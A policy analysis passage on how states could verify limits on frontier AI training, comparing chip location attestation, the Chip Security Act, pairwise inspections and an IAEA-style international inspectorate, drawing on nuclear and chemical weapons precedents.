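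If the automatic tests gave an unclear answer, a human assessor could examine the material and send out a single yes or no for each judgement. Because an assessor's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, Harack and colleagues consider restrictions on the assessor afterwards. These range from a ban on working for governments and major AI companies to years of isolation, which they regard as unworkable in most situations.

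Harack and colleagues suggest a host country that is not closely aligned with either side, or several hosts, so that none could threaten to shut down the whole system. Hosting would give a state such as Switzerland a part in the agreement even if it had no frontier-scale computing of its own. Work on a building could start immediately, but they say that some of its security problems have no publicly known solution. Each state that joined later would also have to satisfy itself about the building and equipment before sending its companies' models there.

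### Location software and the Chip Security Act

Companies have begun to use location checks. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips to prevent theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an optional Nvidia feature that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The resulting software, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

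Nvidia's monitoring software was optional at first. Jacobs judged in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to install it. In November 2026 Nvidia required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has not disclosed any penalties.

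Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far. If each were equivalent to 2.5 H100s, together they would make up about 1.5 per cent of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world total. The data go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and customers can use them to show BIS where their chips are. Other governments get none of the data, so Fleet Intelligence does not yet have the main advantage of attestation.

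In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compared ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rated both on-site inspections and delay-based location checks as highly effective. Inspections are expensive and intrusive, while delay checks reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald suggested running delay checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found delay checks more cost-effective than inspections and recommended adding a small number of visits.

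Each of the two methods can also catch deceptions that the other misses. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers deceived inspectors with non-working server replicas that had genuine-looking labels and serial numbers. Those replicas could not have signed a reply to a challenge. Conversely, an inspector might notice a decoy that answered challenges with a stolen key.

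Congress may soon require some kind of check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone had diverted a chip to a prohibited country.

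A location signal would count as such a mechanism, but so would periodic inspections or company statements, so the Act might not lead to attestation. Rehman objects that operators could move chips before periodic inspections. The Commerce Secretary could also waive some requirements that threatened American competitiveness. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigned for an earlier version, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act doesn't require a remote off switch. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, who cosponsored the Act, plans a stricter bill next year that would make each advanced chip verify a licence before it could operate.

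The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but its later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable.

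Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senior lawmaker whose agreement was needed approved adding the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The Act would cover chips sent abroad but not those in American data centres. It could therefore help show where Emirati chips are, but it would give China no information about Colossus 2.

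Chips already abroad are harder to deal with. The committee's text applies when a company exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, so it might never cover a chip that stays in the same Malaysian data centre. Fleet Intelligence works on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but TecnoAndroid reports that it offers attestation only on the two later generations. This limitation seems to be partly due to software, because Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of delay checks on H100s.

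Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. Third states have about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, which would cost nearly $100 billion to replace at MIRI's price of roughly $31,000 each. Many of these chips probably could support attestation, so the actual cost would be lower, but it would still be a strong reason to fit separate devices to the older chips instead of replacing them.

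### What each new partner adds

Once chips sign statements and landmarks record the replies, a second government can read the record almost as easily as the first. To do so, it needs the public keys, a server and some engineers.

Before relying on the hardware, a new partner would want its engineers to examine the chip's design, the factory and the process for updating the software. One examination would cover every host that used the same design. If ten states relied on one Nvidia design and one Huawei design, and each examined both, they would need 20 examinations, compared with 90 inspecting relationships if every state inspected the other nine. But Nvidia would have to show its most valuable secrets to ten governments, and it would probably refuse some of them.

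The parties would also have to agree who controls the keys. Anyone able to register new keys could give a fake device a valid identity. The states could divide this power so that several of them had to act together. Harack and colleagues consider a similar division for systems that license chips to operate. If every key holder must agree, each has a veto, and destroying one key can stop the system. If any seven of ten holders are enough, eight states friendly to the United States could act without China. The states would have to renegotiate this arrangement when a new member joined.

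Even with attestation, someone has to inspect each device for tampering, checking that it is still attached to the right chips and that nobody has opened it. If every partner insists on sending its own team, the cost of inspection grows with both the number of partners and the number of sites.

The host also has to decide what each partner may see. Jacobs describes software that records power use, how busy each chip is and how well the links between chips perform. A rival company could use these measurements to learn much about how a model was trained. India might share them with Britain but show China only the number and location of its chips. The system could encrypt each part of the data for different readers, but negotiators would have to work out the permissions one partner at a time.

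For a rough comparison, suppose a host has ten sites and an inspection visit costs one unit. With inspections alone, each partner visits every site once a month, or 120 visits a year, because a forbidden run might take only 90 days. With attestation, the shared system costs 300 units a year. Each partner spends another 30 on examining hardware, managing keys and negotiating access, and 10 on visiting every site once a year to look for tampering. The annual total is 300 units plus 40 for each partner.

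| Partners | Inspections alone | Attestation, each partner does its own checks | Attestation, partners share one set of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 380 | 340 |
| 5 | 600 | 500 | 340 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 700 | 340 |

When partners do their own checks, attestation becomes cheaper than going without it at the fourth partner. Each additional partner then adds 40 units of cost with attestation, compared with 120 without it. Attestation also benefits the host. With ten partners, each site would receive ten foreign teams a year, compared with more than two a week without attestation.

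These figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the shared system cost 600 units, attestation would become cheaper only at the eighth partner. If each partner's own examinations and negotiations cost 110 units instead of 30, a new partner would add 120 units under either method, and attestation would never become cheaper. The last column shows the opposite case, where the partners trust a joint examination and a joint inspection team, so another partner adds almost nothing to the cost.

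The example also suggests that the United States and China might not build the system soon enough. With only each other to check, they could reasonably decide that inspectors were cheaper. By the time several other states wanted to join, the two powers might have millions more chips to fit with devices.

### Whether China would trust American-designed devices

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, which Nvidia denies, according to TRT World. The suspicion is reasonable, because a chip that answers servers run by an American company could help the US government map China's data centres. Chinese engineers can read the code Nvidia has published for Fleet Intelligence, the program that customers install, but they can't learn from it what the chip's circuits are doing.

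The United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips. A signature from a Huawei chip would prove little if Beijing could order the company to put the same key in another chip. Each government would therefore have good reason to prefer separate devices that both countries had helped to make.

Engineers could test such devices by taking some apart. Suppose a jointly supervised factory makes 1,000 devices, and each monitors 128 chips. To hide a run on 35,000 chips, a state would have to alter about 270 of the devices. If the other side took apart ten at random, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding an altered one. A state that wanted to spy might need only one altered device in a sensitive building, and the same sample would have only a 1 per cent chance of including it. Sampling could therefore give good assurance against a large hidden training run, but little against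 theft of secrets. The devices would also need seals and regular visits, since someone could alter them after they left the factory.

On balance, China would probably accept jointly made devices around its own chips long before it accepted American chips that report to American servers.

### Devices that two rivals have approved

A third state would have some reason to trust a device that both the United States and China had examined. Chinese engineers, for example, would have looked hard for any feature that secretly sent data to Washington. But they would have had less reason to look for one that exposed only India's data centres, which both powers might like to see into. Either power might also find a flaw during its examination and keep it secret for its intelligence services to use later.

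States have had similar worries about security equipment before. When the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to control access to Pakistan's nuclear weapons, Pakistani officials feared that it might let Washington stop them from using those weapons. Harack and colleagues note that no method available at the time could resolve this doubt.

A third state could reduce the risk by drawing its devices at random from the batch that the United States and China use. A flaw in the whole batch would then expose the two powers as well. Limiting the devices to short messages in a fixed format would leave little room for stolen data, and the host could measure everything they sent out of the building. The third state could also ask for a share of the keys, so that the two powers could not approve new devices without its consent.

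How much hardware examination a state would demand depends on its relations with the United States and China. The UAE already relies on American companies to run much of its planned computing and might accept their assurances. Britain could rely on American examinations and send a few of its own experts. India would probably insist on taking devices apart in its own laboratories, and would want to repeat the work whenever the design changed.

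## When an international inspectorate does better than pairwise arrangements

If India took verification devices apart in its own laboratories, other states would probably want to do the same, and each would also want to send its own people to data centres. An international inspectorate could do this work once for all of them. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, argues that an internationally accepted method could create a "common, trusted source of information" about AI.

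The argument for an inspectorate when many states develop advanced AI has four premises:

1. Each state needs assurance about all the others.
2. Pairwise checks repeat the same work.
3. Inspectors from many rival states expose more secrets than one common team.
4. All members can accept a common body's findings.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise holds if governments fear what a model itself could do, because Brazil would then have as much reason to worry about a forbidden training run in Norway as about one in Argentina. If governments mainly fear losing a race to a particular rival, the premise fails, because many pairs of states would need no agreement.

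A common inspectorate avoids repeated visits, which matters more because inspectors are scarce than because visits are expensive. In the earlier example of ten states with 40 sites, visiting every site four times a year would take 1,440 visits if each state sent its own inspectors, and 160 if a common body did. IAEA safeguards, the checks that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, cost €178 million in 2022 and included 2,975 verifications in the field, or about €60,000 each including laboratories and office staff. At that price, the pairwise visits would cost €86 million a year and the common body's €10 million. Data centres may be several times more expensive to check than reactors, but governments could still afford the pairwise visits, given that a single site in Indiana costs $35 billion. Finding inspectors would be harder, because ten governments would compete with one another,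 and with AI companies, for the few engineers who understand these clusters.

A common team would reduce the number of foreigners who learn a host's secrets, but its records would be an attractive target for spies. In the earlier example, a host that admitted nine states had a 37 per cent chance a year of at least one leak. Across ten such hosts, an average of 3.7 would suffer a leak each year. If an inspectorate had a 10 per cent chance a year of a breach that exposed the secrets of all ten, the average would fall to one host a year, but all the losses would come at once.

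The last premise, that everyone will accept the findings, is the weakest. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Russia has rejected findings by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) that blamed its ally Syria for chemical attacks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board accepts that rivals may struggle to find a third party they all trust, and sees this as a reason to rely more on hardware.

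An inspectorate's findings can still be useful when a powerful state ignores them. France and Germany pointed to the inspectors' progress when they opposed the invasion of Iraq. An AI inspectorate would probably be more useful to states like these, which cannot easily gather the evidence themselves, than to the United States or China.

### What the IAEA and the OPCW cost

The IAEA and the OPCW are the two largest inspectorates for weapons treaties. The OPCW finished verifying the destruction of its members' declared chemical weapons in 2023, and most of its routine inspections are now at chemical plants.

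| | IAEA safeguards | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 191 states with safeguards agreements | 193 states |
| Inspectors | More than 275 | Roughly 100 to 150 |
| Inspections a year | More than 3,150 | 241 at chemical plants |
| Yearly budget | €171.4 million | About €80 million |
| Cost per member | About €900,000 | About €400,000 |

The nuclear budget comes from IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), which allots 39 per cent of the agency's operating budget for 2026 to verification. The number of inspections is from 2024, when IAEA teams visited more than 1,380 sites. Madden, in *Viewpoint*, gives a more recent count of 192 states under safeguards. The number of inspectors comes from an older IAEA brochure and is less certain, since heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher figure. The OPCW's budget and staff figures are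 approximate, and its inspection count is typical of the years just before the COVID-19 pandemic.

The OPCW's whole budget divided by its number of plant inspections is about €330,000 per inspection, more than five times the IAEA's figure. That budget also covers training, laboratories and investigations of alleged attacks, so an ordinary visit costs much less. But the difference shows that the average cost per inspection is high when an organisation spreads high fixed costs over few inspections. An AI inspectorate with 40 sites would have the same problem.

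Most of the IAEA's safeguards work takes place away from the sites. In 2023 its staff spent 14,302 days in the field, or about 52 days for each of 275 inspectors. The safeguards department had 858 employees in 2022, roughly three for every inspector, and maintained more than 1,400 cameras.

Even a much more intrusive AI inspectorate would be cheap compared with the data centres. Suppose it kept ten inspectors permanently at each of 40 sites, with the same ratio of other staff to inspectors. It would need about 1,250 employees and would cost €260 million a year at the IAEA's average cost per employee. That is less than 1 per cent of the price of the Indiana site.

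These budgets cannot show whether an inspectorate becomes cheaper than pairwise arrangements at the tenth state, as it does in the earlier invented example, because the totals don't separate the cost of running the organisation from the cost of adding a member, and many IAEA members have almost nothing to inspect.

### Effort spent on low-risk states

If an inspectorate applies the same rules to every member, it may spend most of its time in countries that nobody suspects. The IAEA traditionally planned its inspections by the type and amount of nuclear material at each site. In the 1980s well over half of its effort went to Canada, West Germany and Japan, which had large civilian nuclear industries. Iraq had little declared material and received few inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a complex they had been visiting.

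The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which a state reports more of its activities, such as uranium mining and nuclear research, and gives inspectors wider access. If several years of evidence show no sign of undeclared activity, the agency can reach a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It then reduces some routine checks. For example, it can check spent reactor fuel once a year instead of the usual every three months.

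The agency calls this system "integrated safeguards". At the end of 2022, it applied to 69 of the 74 states that had received the broader conclusion, according to the Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). Progress since then has been slow. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) counts 75 states with the broader conclusion and another 63 that the agency is still evaluating.

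States with very little nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most inspections. About 100 of the 190 states under safeguards had one in 2023. Of these, 21 still used the original version, which gives the IAEA so little access that it can no longer draw a conclusion about those states. An AI agreement could offer similar terms to states with, for example, fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents. Each state would declare its chips once a year, but the inspectorate should keep the right to visit, and the exemption should end automatically if the state bought more chips.

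Adjusting inspections to risk leads to complaints of bias. When the IAEA began planning its work around each state as a whole, Russia and several other members objected that officials would have too much discretion and might rely on intelligence from rival governments. An AI inspectorate could avoid some of these complaints by allocating visits in proportion to computing power. But the United States has received 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022, so it would get about 115 of 160 visits, while China would get 16. Washington would probably object to this as strongly as Beijing would to visits based on suspicion.

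### Slow creation, politics and limits on access

International inspectorates take a long time to become effective. The IAEA's Statute entered into force in 1957, but its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The model agreement for much wider inspections dates from the early 1970s. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, after more than a decade of negotiations, and the OPCW opened four years later. If the largest AI site kept doubling its computing capacity every seven months, it would grow more than a hundredfold in four years.

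An inspectorate also loses its evidence when a host shuts it out. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that a national law could not change Iran's obligations under its safeguards agreement (IAEA, 2025). In a February 2026 letter, Iran called the normal use of safeguards "legally untenable" under continuing threats (quoted in IAEA, 2026). The agency stopped all fieldwork in Iran that month because of renewed fighting. By June it had resumed inspections at one power plant, but Grossi told the board that it had gone almost a year without access to the sites attacked in 2025 and could not verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026).

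Iran could have excluded American or Israeli inspectors just as easily, so this case doesn't favour pairwise checks of access. Pairwise arrangements do have the advantage that a state whose inspectors are shut out can respond at once, whereas an inspectorate would have to report the refusal to its members and wait for them to agree on a response.

Member states vote on compliance as allies and rivals. In June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to bring about the attack. The board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China each have a veto there, so an AI inspectorate that relied on the Council for enforcement could not punish either of them.

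Large states have also put pressure on the heads of inspectorates. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove the OPCW's first head, José Bustani, and members dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. heise online reports that the Bush administration wiretapped ElBaradei because it thought he was too lenient with Iran.

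Inspection missions have leaked information, and some have provided cover for espionage. In the 1990s American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to listen to Iraqi military communications. When this came out in 1999, it damaged trust in the inspectors. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers caught trying to hack the OPCW from a car near its headquarters. AI companies' secrets would be worth far more to a rival than most of what chemical inspectors see.

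The two bodies depend on the same governments for money. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) reports that members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the agency had charged them for 2025. Members also froze the 2026 budget at the previous year's level, though the agency's workload is growing. An AI inspectorate could reduce this dependence by charging the owners of chips, although governments could still stop their companies from paying. A fee of €10 a year for each of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would raise €171 million, almost exactly what the IAEA plans to spend on verification.

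A chip fee would not reduce the need for members' intelligence to find hidden data centres. Most of that intelligence would come from the United States and China, which could withhold whatever embarrassed them or their partners.

### How Argentina and Brazil joined two systems

Argentina and Brazil kept direct checks on each other while giving other countries independent evidence. In the 1970s and 1980s they were rivals, neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each had a secret programme to enrich uranium. Argentina announced its programme in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. Their presidents then began visiting each other's previously secret plants, which let each side's officials see that the other was not close to a bomb.

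In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. Argentine inspectors check Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. Most of them work for nuclear organisations at home and join ABACC only for particular missions, so the permanent staff can be small. A commission with two members from each country supervises the work.

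Other governments had no strong reason to believe Argentina and Brazil when they vouched for each other. In December 1991, the two countries therefore signed a four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, and it entered into force in March 1994. The IAEA inspects the same sites as ABACC and reaches its own conclusions. The two agencies coordinate their visits and share some equipment to limit duplication. The IAEA's Statute allows it to apply safeguards to a bilateral arrangement when the parties ask (IAEA, 2026).

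Brazil protected valuable technology under this system by putting panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant so that inspectors could not see their design. After a dispute in 2004, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let it monitor the uranium entering and leaving without a full view of the machines. AI inspectors could try something similar by measuring the data passing between groups of chips. This would reveal much less than measuring the weight and enrichment of uranium does, because the amount of data leaving a group of chips does not show what they computed.

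ABACC is a better precedent for the design of a US–China arrangement than for its chances of success. Argentina and Brazil had returned to civilian government and improved their relations before they created it. Neither had nuclear weapons, and they had few sites to inspect. The United States and China have much larger AI industries and trust each other much less. They could still follow the same order, starting with direct checks and later inviting a common body to confirm the results.

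The United States has also handed pairwise checks over to the IAEA. Its early nuclear sales agreements let it send inspectors to the buyer, but the IAEA began to take over this work under a 1963 agreement with Japan. Washington could one day have an international inspectorate take over the reports and site visits it requires from buyers of AI chips, which would give China and other states evidence they don't receive now.

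### An IAEA for AI

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes an International AI Agency in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Like the IAEA, it would promote the technology and check for misuse. It would grow in five phases, in which national AI safety institutes would first test leading models, then share their methods, agree common safeguards at AI summits, monitor whether companies follow them, and finally try out inspections of the largest data centres.

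Access to chips would give states a reason to join. Under the "Secure Chips Agreement" that Belfield proposes alongside the agency, members would not sell large numbers of advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. The NPT restricts nuclear exports in a similar way. Belfield thinks the rule could work better for AI because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while export-controlled nuclear goods have six to 59 manufacturers each.

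Belfield answers three common objections. Critics say that governments don't agree on the dangers of advanced AI, and he replies that tests of new models will produce the evidence. They also say that AI is intangible software, and he replies that training it requires expensive chips and a lot of electricity. Some consider the IAEA a failure, but he says most assessments find it remarkably successful. His point about hardware is convincing for the largest training runs, but it will weaken as better algorithms let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips.

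Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, which would make it less useful for extending a US–China agreement. He cites the general hostility between the two countries, China's objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage, though he was writing in 2024, before the present talks. An allied agency could inspect Britain, Japan and perhaps the UAE, but Beijing would have little more reason to trust its reports than Washington's.

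### Certification of national regulators

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions instead of inspecting companies. Belfield compares it with the international bodies that oversee aviation safety, shipping and money laundering. The organisation would set minimum standards, then check whether a country had suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. Countries that passed would refuse to import products that depended on AI from countries that failed, and might refuse to sell those countries chips.

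A certification system would need few international staff. With ten states, it might conduct ten audits a year instead of 160 site visits, and the auditors would not have to see any company's code. They could also test the regulator's records. In one design described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a developer notifies its host government or an international body before a large training run, and the company providing the chips verifies the notice before granting access. An auditor could sample the provider's large contracts and check whether the regulator had a notice for each.

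Certification works much less well when the government itself is cheating. If the UAE secretly ordered a forbidden training run at G42, its own regulator would be unlikely to report it, however good the country's laws were. Honest governments may also enforce their laws poorly. The tax reviews described earlier found that enforcement was weaker than the laws on paper. Certification would suit countries such as Britain and Japan, which trust each other's governments but worry about reckless companies. It would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other.

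Belfield sees certification and direct inspection as two ends of a spectrum. An organisation could begin by auditing regulators, then inspect a few data centres each year to check whether the regulators' accounts are accurate.

### Two powers and a body for the rest

In a mixed design, the United States and China would inspect each other, and an international body would inspect every other state. Ten states would need nine agreements: one between the two powers and eight between the body and the other states. With four visits a year to each of the 40 sites in the example, the two powers would make 104 visits to each other's sites and the body would make 56. Each site would receive one foreign team at a time, as it would with a single inspectorate.

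The two powers would probably prefer this design because they lose information if they rely on someone else. Suppose their own inspectors would detect 80 per cent of forbidden runs, while the international body, with less access, would detect 70 per cent and publish nine out of ten of its findings. The body's members would then learn of 63 per cent of forbidden runs, so direct inspection is clearly better for the United States and China. A third state that depended on reports from Washington would learn of only 56 per cent under the earlier assumptions, so it would do better with the body. If political pressure cut the share of findings the body published to seven in ten, its members would learn of 49 per cent, and the third state would do better relying on Washington.

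Third states would object that the inspectorate inspected them but not the two powers, much as they have objected to the NPT. The inspectorate could partly answer this by joining some of the visits between the two powers, as the IAEA does alongside ABACC. If it joined one in eight, its staff would make 13 visits a year and could give every member a short statement on whether the two powers appeared to be keeping to the limits.

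The United States and Russia once came close to accepting this kind of outside check. From 1996 to 2002 they worked out with the IAEA how the agency could verify plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons were made. The three developed equipment that would show only whether an object met agreed criteria, and they drafted a model agreement, but neither government put it into practice. The problem of protecting secrets could therefore be at least partly solved, but the two governments saw too little benefit in letting the IAEA in.

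The MIRI draft gives the United States and China each a veto over the technical body, which makes the body more acceptable to them but less credible to other states. A compromise would let the two powers block changes to the training limit but not the publication of inspection findings.

### Conditions that favour each design

The best design depends on how many states host frontier-scale computing and whom they distrust. The numbers below are rough because they depend partly on the invented costs used earlier.

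| Design | Host states | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Full pairwise inspection | Two to about five | Rivals trust only their own inspectors and can protect their secrets from each one |
| Two hubs | About three to 20 | Third states don't need direct evidence about one another |
| One inspectorate | About ten or more | All major hosts accept common staff, and no single member can block findings |
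| Certification | Any number | States trust other governments but not their companies |
| Mixed design | About five to 20 | The two powers insist on direct checks, and third states accept fewer rights |

How much states trust one another can matter more than how many there are. Four hosts with bitter regional rivalries might need an inspectorate to avoid admitting one another's officials, while twenty might manage with two hubs if most were American or Chinese allies that cared little about one another. Members of a single inspectorate can suspect each other, but they must trust its staff to be competent, keep secrets and report violations by powerful states.

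If only one or two third states host frontier-scale computing by 2028, host agreements or two hubs would be faster to set up than a new organisation. With five or more, the mixed design looks better, especially if those states include rivals such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia. A single inspectorate for everyone would treat members more equally, but the United States and China would have to accept weaker evidence about each other or pay for a second set of checks.

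The two powers could leave the final design open at the start. Their first agreement could include a clause like the one in the IAEA's Statute, allowing them to ask an outside body to inspect alongside them. They could also agree on inspection records that such a body could read, so it would not have to start by recounting every chip.
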